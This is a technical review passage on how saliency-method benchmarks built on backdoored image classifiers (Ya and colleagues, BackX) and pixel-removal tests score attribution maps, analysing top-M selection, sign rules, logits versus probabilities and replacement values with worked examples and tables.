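For the white square in the corner on CIFAR-10, LIME's IoU rose from 0.002 to 0.979. The sign correction can't explain this rise, because it applies to gradients and LIME doesn't use any. The rectangle can't explain much of it either. With nine pixels selected, one wrong pixel lowers an image's IoU from 1 to 0.80, so an average of 0.979 over 100 images means LIME's top nine pixels were exactly the trigger in at least 90 of them. A rectangle around those pixels would also be exactly the trigger, so LIME would still have scored at least 0.90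 with rectangles.

The old score must therefore have gone wrong earlier, when the cut-off and the edge detector processed the map. A rectangle around the entire image would have had an IoU of 0.009, more than four times LIME's score. So in at least seven images out of ten, the old pipeline's rectangle can't have contained the whole trigger, or there was no rectangle at all. A low cut-off could have caused this, for example, by selecting every pixel and leaving a uniform mask with no edges. Feature ablation scored 0.54 with the same edge detector on the same model, so the detector could handle a trigger this small, and the cut-off is the more likely cause.

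The best evidence about the rectangle comes from changing the trigger from the square to the compass-like pattern. With the trigger in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, feature ablation's old score fell from 0.54 to 0.14, and its rank fell from first to third. Its corrected score fell only from 0.49 to 0.39, and it stayed third. This fits the complaint about complicated shapes, but each trigger had its own model, so differences between the models may also have affected the scores.

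### What top-M selection does to the scores

Let the selection and the trigger each contain $M$ pixels, and let $o$ be the number of pixels they share. Precision and recall then have the same denominator, so both equal $p = o/M$. The union contains $2M - o$ pixels, which gives

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{o}{2M - o} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

IoU rises whenever $p$ rises, so on a single image precision, recall and IoU must all rank the methods the same way. With a nine-pixel trigger, only ten scores are possible:

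| Correct pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1 |
| IoU | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |

Precision and IoU can rank methods differently once the scores are averaged over images. Every correct pixel adds the same amount to precision, but the ninth adds 0.20 to IoU while the first adds only 0.06. Mean IoU therefore favours methods that find every pixel in some images and none in others. Suppose one method finds all nine pixels in half of the images and none in the rest, while another finds five in every image. The second method has the higher mean precision (0.56 to 0.50), but the first has the higher mean IoU (0.50 to 0.38).

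Top-M selection also makes most normalisation irrelevant, because it uses only the order of the pixel values. If $\varphi$ is a strictly increasing function, then $\varphi(a_i) > \varphi(a_j)$ exactly when $a_i > a_j$, so the same $M$ pixels are selected. Dividing by the maximum, stretching the map to run from 0 to 1, and taking the square root of a map without negative values all leave the selection unchanged. With a fixed threshold, these operations can change the selection. For example, of four pixels with values 1.00, 0.64, 0.25 and 0.09, two exceed a threshold of 0.45. Their square roots are 1.00, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.30, and three of those exceed it.

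Taking absolute values can change the order of pixels. A pixel at −0.9 ranks below one at +0.5 when signs are kept, but above it when they are removed. Top-M selection therefore removes the effect of scale, but the sign rule matters as much as before, so Ya and colleagues needed a correction for each.

### Whether knowing the trigger's size decides the ranking

Someone who uses a saliency map to look for an unknown backdoor doesn't know how large the trigger is, but Top-M selection uses that size to compute the score. For example, two maps might both have a value of 1.0 on the trigger, while outside it one is at zero and the other is at 0.95 across half of the image. Both get a perfect IoU, yet anyone looking at the second map would conclude that half of the image mattered.

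The objection is right that the corrected score measures whether the trigger's pixels rank highest in the map, not where the important region ends. The score also can't distinguish a region that is too large from one that is too small, because top-M selection makes precision and recall equal. Grad-CAM made both errors in the original benchmark, on different networks, and they would look alike under the corrected score.

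Ya and colleagues tested whether this changes the ranking. They kept the other two corrections and replaced top-M selection with Otsu's method, a 1979 algorithm that sets each map's cut-off at the value that best separates its pixels into two groups. It doesn't use the trigger's size, so a map can score lower for having a blurred boundary.

The ranking barely changed. LIME came first on both datasets and Grad-CAM last, and no method's average rank moved by more than 0.5. The most visible difference was on CIFAR-10, where occlusion and feature ablation tied at 2.5 instead of taking second and third place. The figures contain at least one error, since four whole-number ranks can't average 4.4. LIME therefore still came first when the cut-off adapted to each map instead of relying on the trigger's size.

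The test is limited because Ya and colleagues report only ranks for it, and every method's IoU could have dropped sharply without changing the order. The corrected scores also had wide gaps between LIME, occlusion, feature ablation and the gradient methods, so only a large disturbance would have reordered them. In addition, maps made of flat blocks, like LIME's, suit an algorithm that looks for two groups of values. Knowing the size could matter more among methods with smoother maps and closer scores.

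### Patterns that nobody planted

Ya and colleagues consider a problem they call trigger generalisation more serious than the three scoring steps. A backdoor benchmark treats the planted trigger as the region the model uses, but a backdoored model may also respond to other patterns.

They looked for such patterns with Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detection method that searches for a small patch that can push any image into a chosen class. They ran it 1,000 times from random starting points on models with the white square. Many of the patterns it found were far from the planted trigger and activated the backdoor more strongly than the trigger did, as measured by the model's loss.

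They then scored the methods with three of these patterns per dataset as the ground truth, using the corrected protocol. LIME's average rank worsened from 1.00 to 2.00 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.25 to 3.00 on GTSRB, where feature ablation ranked first. LIME's IoU was between 0.07 and 0.34, compared with at least 0.88 for the planted triggers. Ya and colleagues conclude that results from ordinary backdoors are unreliable.

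This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. A pattern found by a search may not look like a neat white square, and LIME may do badly on it because no super-pixel fits. Finding a pattern that works elsewhere in the image is also weak evidence of which pixels the model uses when the planted trigger is present. Even models without a planted backdoor can have patterns that push most images into one class, known as universal adversarial perturbations. Ya and colleagues treat these as potential triggers, but acknowledge that perturbations and triggers may differ and may be impossible to tell apart.

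They also raise a more direct threat to the ground truth, which is that the model may have learned only part of the trigger. If it used only four of the nine pixels, a method that ranked those four first and then five background pixels would be right about the model but score 0.29.

### Training the model to ignore other patterns

The proposed remedy is to train the model so that only the planted trigger works. In each round of training, an inner search looks for the most effective alternative pattern that hardly overlaps with the trigger, and the model then learns to classify images with that pattern correctly. Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its true class, $y_t$ for the backdoor's class, $x^{\text{trig}}$ for the image with the planted trigger and $x^{\text{alt}}$ for the image with the alternative pattern. The training procedure minimises

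$$\sum_{(x,\,y)} \Big[ L\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda_3\, L\big(f(x^{\text{trig}}), y_t\big) + \lambda_4\, L\big(f(x^{\text{alt}}), y\big) \Big]$$

where $f$ is the model and $L$ is the loss, which is small when the model gives the class in its second argument. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images, the second keeps the backdoor working, and the third removes the effect of the alternative. Ya and colleagues set both weights, $\lambda_3$ and $\lambda_4$, to 1. The search rejects candidates that are too large, too weak or too close to the planted trigger, and tries again.

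Searches with Neural Cleanse then found far fewer working alternatives. On CIFAR-10, 63 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, compared with all 1,000 on the ordinary backdoored model. The share of successful patterns whose IoU with the trigger exceeded 0.3 rose from 42 to 100 per cent. Two other search methods also improved on CIFAR-10, but they produced only 12 and 6 successful patterns.

The results aren't quite comparable because Ya and colleagues tuned each search to its model. On CIFAR-10, the penalty on large patterns was more than 1,000 times as strong for the retrained model as for the ordinary one. A stronger penalty leads to smaller patterns, which may account for part of the difference.

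Retraining also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92 to 78 per cent. Ya and colleagues reply that the models exist only for evaluation and that the trigger still works on more than 90 per cent of images. Their reply is fair with regard to the ground truth, but it leaves open whether a ranking from such unusual models applies to ordinary ones.

Correcting the ground truth hardly affected the ranking, although correcting the scoring had changed it drastically. With the corrected scoring, LIME, occlusion and feature ablation took the first three places in that order on both datasets, just as they had on the ordinary backdoored models. The largest change in any method's average rank was one place, on GTSRB, where Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM now tied.

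Ya and colleagues also asked ten people to grade maps for ten GTSRB images, and the average ranks matched the benchmark's exactly for all seven methods. This suggests that the score reflects what people see in a map. The match can't show that the model relies on the whole trigger, because people can't see that in a heatmap.

The training does not ensure it either. The search only allows alternatives that overlap the planted trigger by at most 5 per cent of the trigger's area, which is less than half a pixel for a nine-pixel square. A pattern made of four of those nine pixels would exceed that limit, so the training never teaches the model to ignore it. Ya and colleagues found one pattern on a retrained GTSRB model that had an IoU of 0.35 with the planted trigger but activated the backdoor in 94 per cent of images, compared with 90 per cent for the trigger itself.

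## Separate sign rules for each family of methods in BackX

Ya and colleagues took absolute values for every method but didn't report the effect of that change alone. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tested the sign rule separately in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* and concluded that one rule doesn't suit every method. Their benchmark, BackX, also uses backdoored models. They treat the sign rule and the choice of output as confounders, which can change a method's score even when the benchmark is sound.

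### Restoring the image pixel by pixel

BackX starts with two copies of an image, one clean and one with the trigger. A saliency method produces a map for the copy with the trigger, and the map ranks its pixels. Yang and colleagues then replace the highest-ranked pixels with those from the clean copy. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, the partly restored image is

$$\hat{x}^{(k)}_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } i \in S_k \\ x^{\text{trig}}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

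where $x$ is the clean image and $x^{\text{trig}}$ the one with the trigger. When the trigger is a small patch, the two copies are identical everywhere else, so replacing a background pixel changes nothing. A method that ranks background pixels highly wastes part of its allowance but doesn't damage the image.

Two measures follow. With $N$ test images, trigger pixels $G$, model $f$ and the backdoor's class $y_t$, they are

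$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\hat{x}^{(k)}_n) = y_t\big], \qquad \text{trigger recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|S_{k,n} \cap G_n|}{|G_n|}$$

The attack success rate is the share of partly restored images that the model still assigns to the backdoor's class, so lower is better. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that the map highlights, so higher is better. When $k$ equals the trigger's size, recall equals precision, as with any top-M selection.

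The attack success rate resembles the recovering rate of Lin and colleagues, but BackX counts it as a success for the map when an image moves from the backdoor's class to a third, wrong class, which the older benchmark counts as a failure. More importantly, BackX fixes $k$, so a map can no longer score well just by restoring most of the image.

Both measures are useful when a model has learned only part of the trigger, say four of its nine pixels. Suppose one method finds those four pixels plus five from the background, and another finds the five unused trigger pixels plus four from the background. The second method has the higher trigger recall, 0.56 to 0.44, but the first does better on attack success rate because it disables the backdoor, which the second leaves intact.

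If losing a third of the trigger is enough to disable the backdoor, a method that finds 40 per cent of the trigger may score as well on attack success rate as one that finds all of it. Partly restored images also contain trigger fragments, which the model may never have seen in training.

### Nine methods with and without signs

In the sign experiment, Yang and colleagues restored as many pixels as the trigger covers. They compared the original scores with their absolute values for nine methods from three families, on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet.

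Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM did better with absolute values on all three datasets. For integration-based methods (Integrated Gradients and its relatives), the benefit of absolute values shrank as the dataset's mean pixel value fell.

A constructed example shows why the families can differ. Suppose the trigger is a 3×3 chequerboard with five white pixels (value 1) and four black ones (value 0). The model's output rises by 1 for each unit of brightness in the white positions, falls by 1 for each unit in the black positions, and ignores the rest of the image. All nine pixels therefore matter, since the trigger works only if the black pixels are dark.

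The plain gradient is +1 at the white positions and −1 at the black ones. If the signs are kept, the black positions rank below the entire background, although their darkness is part of what activates the backdoor. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by each pixel's change from the baseline, so its scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, the black pixels don't change and get a score of zero.

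IG-Uniform, which Yang and colleagues also tested, starts from random noise instead. A black pixel differs from these baselines by −0.5 on average, so a derivative of −1 gives it an average attribution of +0.5. The table assumes that ties with background pixels count against the trigger.

| Method | White pixels | Black pixels | Recall, signed | Recall, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | +1 | −1 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
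| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | +1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients, averaged noise baselines | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Taking absolute values helps only the plain gradient here. With averaged noise baselines, the multiplication has already made the scores positive, and with a black baseline there are no negative scores to recover.

Making the dark squares grey suggests that taking absolute values could help less when pixels are darker. If the squares have a value of 0.6, Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives them −0.6, and taking absolute values lifts them well above the background. If their value is 0.05, the score is −0.05, and even a little noise elsewhere in the map will outrank it once the sign is removed.

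That may partly explain the trend Yang and colleagues found, but their trend concerns the average brightness of a dataset, and my grey squares are part of the trigger. Three datasets are also too few to isolate the effect of brightness, because they differ in image size, content and number of classes (10 in CIFAR-10, 43 in GTSRB and 1,000 in the standard ImageNet task). Darkening the images of a single dataset without changing the trigger would be a more direct test.

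### Why Grad-CAM hardly reacts

Since Grad-CAM's final ReLU would have made the two rules identical, Yang and colleagues removed it before comparing them. The results barely differed.

This is plausibly because the map is coarse. On ResNet-50, one cell covers 1,024 image pixels and a 20×20 trigger only 400, so the selected pixels come from a small area around the strongest cell. Taking absolute values moves the selection only if some negative cell is larger in magnitude than the strongest positive one. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation error rose sharply when they removed the ReLU. That is compatible with this explanation because they drew a box around a whole object, which depends on much more of the map than its peak.

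Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, but its signs behave like those of a gradient method. If the Grad-CAM map has been through its ReLU, it has no negative values, so every negative value in the product comes from guided backpropagation. The pixels inside a highlighted patch can then have mixed signs, as in a plain gradient map.

### Logits or probabilities

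Second, Yang and colleagues examined whether the map should explain the logit or the probability of the backdoor's class. The effect of this choice depended on the method's family and the number of classes.

Rearranging the formula for the derivative of the probability $P_c$ shows one way in which the family could matter:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c(1 - P_c)\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{P_k}{1 - P_c}\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

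The sum is the average derivative of the rival logits, weighted by their probabilities. The factor in front, $P_c(1-P_c)$, is the same for every pixel, so for a plain gradient it scales the map without changing the order of the pixels. Both BackX measures depend only on that order. Switching from logits to probabilities can therefore change a plain gradient's score only through the rival logits.

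Integrated Gradients averages derivatives over many points on a path, and the factor differs from point to point. It is 0.25 where the probability is 0.5 but about 0.01 where the probability is 0.99, so explaining the probability gives the first point about 25 times as much weight as the second. Explaining the logit adds no such weighting. For this family, the choice of output changes both which part of the path dominates the map and whether rival classes affect it.

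The number of classes affects the same factor. If the model gives every class an equal probability of $1/K$ at the baseline, where $K$ is the number of classes, the factor is 0.09 with 10 classes, 0.02 with 43 and 0.001 with 1,000. The start of the path therefore counts for less as the number of classes grows. These values follow from the formula and the simple assumption of equal probabilities at the baseline, and real models may well behave differently.

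In the first version of the paper, the main text assigns an output to each family of methods, but two appendices contradict that assignment. The output can affect the order of the pixels, so anyone reproducing the comparison would have to determine from the code or the scores which output was used for each family.

### The case for keeping signs

In BackX, Yang and colleagues use absolute values for gradient-based methods and original scores for integration-based ones. They argue that original scores preserve the axioms behind the integration-based methods. One of these axioms is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline.

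Suppose the probability rises from 0.05 at the baseline to 0.95 at the image, and three pixels have scores of +0.8, +0.5 and −0.4. The scores add up to 0.9, as they should, because that is the rise in probability. Their absolute values add up to 1.7, which is more than any probability can change, and they don't show which pixel counted against the class.

Completeness is a good reason to keep the signs when measuring how much each pixel contributed, but a weaker one in this benchmark, because neither the attack success rate nor trigger recall uses the sum of the scores. A map could violate completeness badly and still rank every trigger pixel first.

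Users of these methods have not always kept the signs either. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which Yang and colleagues cite for IG-Uniform, shows absolute values in its heatmaps.

### Choosing the rules on the benchmark that ranks the methods

Yang and colleagues used BackX first to choose their setup and then to rank the nine methods. In the worst case, this favors the methods that had the most to gain from tuning. I think the bigger problem is that they chose the sign rules for different reasons. Gradient methods get the rule that raised their scores, while integration-based methods get the rule that fits their theory, even where absolute values would have raised their scores. I'm less worried that the result for the gradient methods is due to chance, because it held on three datasets and the sign rule has only two options.

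Invented figures for trigger recall show what this can do to a ranking:

| Rule | Gradient method | Integration-based method | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed for both | 0.40 | 0.55 | Integration-based |
| Absolute for both | 0.60 | 0.65 | Integration-based |
| Absolute for gradients, signed for integration | 0.60 | 0.55 | Gradient |

The integration-based method wins under either uniform rule but loses under the mixed one. The published directions of the effects do not rule out such a reversal. Reporting the ranking under all three rules would reveal it. Choosing the rules on one set of models and triggers, then ranking the methods on another, would avoid tuning the rules to the cases used for the ranking. Even with both changes, it would remain unclear whether a fair comparison requires the same rule for every method.

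Three of the four people who built BackX also developed LPI, one of the nine methods tested. This conflict of interest doesn't show that they favoured LPI, but it makes an independent test of the setup more valuable.

### The missing perturbation-based methods

BackX leaves out perturbation-based methods, so its ranking can't be compared with the most striking result of Ya and colleagues, in which LIME, occlusion and feature ablation took the first three places. The top method of the nine BackX tests might still rank below all three.

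The omission also leaves open how to handle signs for a group of methods, and what works for gradients may not work for them. With occlusion, for example, if the model gives the backdoor's class a probability of 0.99, hiding a patch can lower that by as much as 0.99 but raise it by only 0.01. Negative scores are then tiny, so taking absolute values should hardly change which pixels rank first. Logits have no such ceiling, and hiding a background patch could raise the logit a lot. Taking absolute values would then wrongly move that patch up the ranking alongside the trigger.

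## Pixel-removal tests with signed and absolute scores

BackX can restore original pixels because it has a clean copy of every image. Ordinary photographs have no such copy, so a removal test replaces pixels with a neutral value, such as black or the average colour, in order of their saliency rank. The researcher then records how the model's output changes. The test needs no ground-truth region, but its result depends on the sign rule, whether the highest- or lowest-ranked pixels are replaced first, and the replacement value.

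### What the sign of a gradient means

In a model with one input, $f(x) = wx$, the gradient is always $w$, but the input contributes $wx$ to the output, so the two have opposite signs whenever $x$ is negative. With $w = 2$ and $x = -0.5$, the gradient is +2 and the contribution is −1. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, use this model to argue that a gradient alone can't give the sign of an importance score. Negative inputs are common because many pipelines rescale input pixels. Brocki and Chung scaled CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pixels to between −1 and 1, which makes values below mid-grey negative.

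The contribution $wx$ itself assumes a comparison with zero. If a test replaces $x$ with some other value $r$, the output falls by $w(x - r)$. For a network with gradient $g_i$ at pixel $i$, the same holds approximately for small changes:

$$\text{drop in output} \approx g_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

Setting $r_i = 0$ gives the gradient times the input. In the example, replacing $x = -0.5$ with $r = -1$, which is black on this scale, lowers the output by $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The pixel's contribution to the output is therefore negative relative to mid-grey ($r = 0$) and positive relative to black.

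Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises balls. The gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background, yet both sets of pixels support the answer "ball". MNIST digits are always white on black, so there a positive gradient does indicate support. On ImageNet, Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that absolute gradients gave clearer pictures, and they suggest this may be because the colours of objects and backgrounds vary.

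Multiplying the gradient by the input can correct the sign, but if black has the value 0, black pixels always score zero, as they do in Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. A black ball therefore never appears in the map. If pixel values ran from −1 to 1, the ball would appear with a positive score, and mid-grey pixels would score zero.

### Removing the top or the bottom of the ranking

The design of a removal test may favour signed or absolute scores even when every sign is correct. Suppose an image has six pixels that contribute +5, +2, +0.5, 0, −1 and −3 to the output. The output is the sum of these contributions, 3.5, and removing a pixel sets its contribution to zero. The table shows the output after a test removes two pixels.

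| Pixels removed | What counts as good | Signed ranking | Absolute ranking | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | A large drop | −3.5 | 1.5 | Signed |
| Lowest-ranked | Little change | 7.5 | 3.0 | Absolute |
| Lowest-ranked | A high output | 7.5 | 3.0 | Signed |

In a signed map, the lowest-ranked pixels are the strongest evidence against the class and the irrelevant pixels are in the middle, whereas in an absolute map the irrelevant pixels rank lowest. A test that favours maps whose lowest-ranked pixels can be removed without changing the output therefore penalises a signed map for correctly identifying evidence against the class.

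### Two MNIST tests of FullGrad

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found a reversal of this kind with their own method, FullGrad. It rests on an exact decomposition of the output of a network with ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

The $b_j$ are the biases, constants that the network adds at its neurons. FullGrad turns the first sum into a map over the image and makes similar maps from the biases of each convolutional layer. It then enlarges these to the size of the image and adds all the maps together. The standard version takes absolute values before adding, so a positive value in one layer can't cancel a negative value in another.

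On MNIST, Srinivas and Fleuret compared versions with and without the absolute values. Their digit-flipping test removes pixels from an image of an 8 to make the model classify it as a 3, and measures the change in the log-odds between the two digits (higher is better). Their pixel-perturbation test turns the least salient pixels black and measures how much the output changes in either direction, as a fraction of its original value (lower is better).

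| Method | Digit flipping | 50% removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad, signed | 12.93 ± 18.20 | 0.19 ± 0.19 | 0.34 ± 0.23 | 0.63 ± 0.27 |
| Plain gradient | 11.92 ± 17.99 | 0.29 ± 0.22 | 0.52 ± 0.27 | 0.88 ± 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.81 ± 20.11 | 0 ± 0 | 0.004 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.33 |
| FullGrad, absolute | 8.26 ± 21.44 | 0.06 ± 0.13 | 0.08 ± 0.11 | 0.55 ± 0.30 |
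| Random | 1.41 ± 8.21 | 0.82 ± 0.28 | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 1.12 ± 0.42 |

Signed FullGrad does best on digit flipping, where absolute FullGrad beats only the random ranking. Integrated Gradients does best on pixel perturbation, where absolute FullGrad beats both signed FullGrad and the plain gradient.

Digit flipping needs signs because the aim is to erase strokes that count for an 8 and against a 3. Suppose one pixel contributes +2 to the 8 and −2 to the 3, and another contributes +2 to both. Subtracting the map for the 3 from the map for the 8 gives 4 for the first pixel and 0 for the second, so only the first is marked for erasing. With absolute values, both differences are 0. Pixel perturbation works like the middle row of the six-pixel table because it counts a rise in the output as the same error as an equal fall.

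The digit-flipping result is weaker than the pixel-perturbation result. In digit flipping, the versions of FullGrad differ by 4.67, while the spreads are around 20, so their order could easily change from one image to the next. The gaps in pixel perturbation are larger relative to their spreads, at least until the test removes 90 per cent of the pixels.

The perfect score of Integrated Gradients probably has more to do with MNIST than with the method. With a black baseline, black pixels get a score of zero, and the test removes pixels by turning them black, which doesn't change pixels that are already black. Strokes cover only about a fifth of a typical MNIST image, so if a map ranks all the black background lowest, the test can remove half of the image's pixels without any effect. The score of exactly 0 also suggests that the test ranked Integrated Gradients by absolute value. If it had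 kept the signs, it would have removed stroke pixels with negative scores first, and the output would have changed. Srinivas and Fleuret also suspect that the method suits the nearly binary images of MNIST.

In Srinivas and Fleuret's pixel-removal tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, FullGrad did worse without absolute values. They advise users to choose how to handle signs according to the metric that matters most for their application. This is reasonable for someone with a definite task, but in a benchmark it favors methods that come in several versions, because each can appear in the version that suits the test.

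### The share of pixels removed

Whether signed or absolute scores do better can also depend on how many pixels a test removes. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) studied gradients of the loss, which is small when the model gives the correct answer. A negative gradient means that brightening the pixel would help the correct class, so they ranked the most negative values first. They replaced removed pixels with the dataset's average value. The table gives accuracy on MNIST images after they removed the highest-ranked pixels. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

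| Share removed | 0 or 1, signed | 0 or 1, absolute | Ten digits, signed | Ten digits, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.741 | 0.955 | 0.585 | 0.693 |
| 30% | 0.435 | 0.671 | 0.459 | 0.368 |
| 50% | 0.430 | 0.553 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| 70% | 0.411 | 0.539 | 0.362 | 0.188 |
| 90% | 0.348 | 0.537 | 0.224 | 0.140 |

Signed gradients do better at every level of pixel removal for models that only distinguish 0 from 1. For models that recognise all ten digits, signed gradients do better at 10 per cent removal and absolute gradients do better from 30 per cent onwards, so the ranking depends on how many pixels are removed.

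In the two-digit test, the signed and absolute rankings damage the image differently. MNIST's test set has 980 zeros and 1,135 ones, so a model that always answers "1" gets 53.7 per cent right. Accuracy under absolute removal settles at exactly that figure, as it would if the images had lost all useful information. Under signed removal, accuracy falls well below 50 per cent, which means the model mostly gives the wrong digit, because signed removal deletes the evidence for the correct digit and leaves the evidence against it. With ten digits, the pixels that signed removal leaves may still contain enough of the original strokes for a correct answer, which would explain why absolute removal eventually lowers accuracy further.

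Removing the lowest-ranked pixels sometimes raised accuracy above its level on the intact images, which is the anomaly in the paper's title. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the 10 per cent of pixels with the lowest signed gradients, the accuracy of the ten-digit models rose from 99.03 to 99.6 per cent. When they ranked pixels by the gradient times the input, accuracy was still 99.3 per cent after they had removed 70 per cent of the pixels. The two-digit models were still 99.5 per cent accurate on images with only two of the 784 original pixels, which lay in the centre for a 1 and off centre for a 0.

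Subramanian and colleagues take this to mean that the models rely too heavily on a small cluster of pixels. Another possibility is that the choice of which pixels to keep reveals the true label to the model, because the pixels are ranked by a loss gradient, which depends on that label. Repeating the test with the gradient of the predicted class would remove this advantage on the images the model gets wrong, which are the only ones where accuracy can improve.

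### The value that replaces a pixel

Using signed gradients, Subramanian and colleagues next tried replacing the removed pixels with the dataset's average and with each image's minimum and maximum. The minimum and the average gave roughly similar curves. The maximum reversed the pattern, so removing the lowest-ranked pixels now caused the damage that removing the highest-ranked ones had caused before.

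The approximation $g_i(x_i - r_i)$ predicts this reversal. The difference $x_i - r_i$ is never negative when $r_i$ is the image's minimum and never positive when $r_i$ is its maximum. Switching from the minimum to the maximum flips the sign of every predicted drop, so the pixels that a signed ranking puts first go from most to least harmful to remove. The average behaves like the minimum on MNIST because most of the image is black, which puts the average at about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

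In one of their examples, they replaced 90 per cent of the pixels in an image of a 1. When they set the lowest-ranked pixels to the average, the model still classified the image as a 1, but when they set those pixels to the maximum, it classified the image as a 0, even though the white pixels in the centre were intact. When they replaced the highest-ranked pixels instead, the model was wrong with the average and correct with the maximum. Subramanian and colleagues point out that both correctly classified images preserve an edge between light and dark. This may be an effect that the approximation misses, since a change from black to white is large.

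Similar values don't always give similar scores. In the test with two remaining pixels, using the minimum instead of the average lowered accuracy from 99.5 to 78.7 per cent.

On photographs, the replacement pixels can themselves affect the model's output. When Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the most salient pixels of ImageNet images, the pixels chosen by several methods changed a VGG-16 network's output about as much as randomly chosen pixels did. Scattered black dots create sharp edges that disrupt the model's output wherever they fall, and random removal scatters them most widely. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore removed the least salient pixels instead. This reduces the influence of the artefacts, but by the logic of the six-pixel example, it also makes the test favour absolute scores instead of signed ones.

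### Retraining after removal

Retraining the model on the altered images is another way to deal with artefacts. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a test called DiffROAR on this idea. They use a saliency map to keep only the top $k$ per cent of the pixels in every training and test image, set the rest to zero and train a new model. They do the same with the bottom $k$ per cent. The score is the difference in accuracy:

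$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A positive score means that the highly ranked pixels are more useful for telling the classes apart. A random ranking scores zero on average.

On CIFAR-10, Shah and colleagues got the same results when they filled the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros. They argue that every image gets the same treatment and the new model learns to cope with it. They checked this on only one dataset, but the contrast with Subramanian and colleagues, who didn't retrain, fits the idea that much of a replacement value's effect comes from the model being unfamiliar with it.

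The main DiffROAR experiments rank pixels by absolute gradient. On standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 networks, DiffROAR was negative when $k$ was below roughly 40 per cent, so the pixels with the smallest absolute gradients were more informative than those with the largest. An appendix repeats the test with the signed score $\text{sgn}(x_i)\,g_i$, which has the same sign as gradient times input but the magnitude of the gradient alone.

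For standard ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the signed scores did better than the absolute scores when $k$ was below 50 per cent. BackX found the opposite for plain gradients, but it used the raw sign of the gradient and a planted trigger. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, signed gradients did no better than a random ranking for a standard network. They did much better for adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to fool them.

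The paper contradicts itself on this last point. According to the introduction to the appendix, signed gradients fail the test on both standard and adversarially trained models, but the detailed account describes positive scores for the adversarially trained Fashion MNIST network at every $k$ below 100 per cent. The detailed account is probably correct, because it is more specific and refers to plotted curves.

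However, DiffROAR requires retraining, and a retrained model can use information that the original ignored, including the positions of the missing pixels. DiffROAR therefore measures how much information about the class the selected pixels contain, which may not be the information the original model used.

### Deletion and insertion can favour different sign rules

Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, tested three changes to five saliency methods without retraining the model: keeping only positive gradients, keeping only negative gradients, and taking absolute values. The methods were SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and two variants of Integrated Gradients. They divided each modified method's score by that of the unmodified method. The table gives the average ratio over the five methods for each change.

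| Dataset and model | Gradients used | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-50 | Positive | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| | Negative | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| | Absolute | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Skin lesions, EfficientNet | Positive | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | Negative | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| | Absolute | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Places365, DenseNet-161 | Positive | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| | Negative | 1.11 | 0.98 |
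| | Absolute | 1.03 | 1.12 |

Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels step by step and measures the area under the curve of the model's output. Insertion starts from a baseline image and adds the highest-ranked pixels back. Positive gradients did best on deletion for all three datasets, and absolute gradients did best on insertion for all three, although the margins on skin lesions were tiny. On ImageNet-S and Places365, taking absolute values improved insertion but worsened deletion compared with the unmodified methods.

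The deletion result fits the six-pixel example, but the insertion result doesn't. In that example, adding back the pixels with the top two signed scores, +5 and +2, gives an output of 7, while using the top two absolute scores, +5 and −3, gives only 2. The insertion result may differ because real networks don't simply add up pixels. A dense patch that includes negative pixels may show a recognisable part of the object, which scattered positive pixels may not. Huang and Liu didn't test this explanation.

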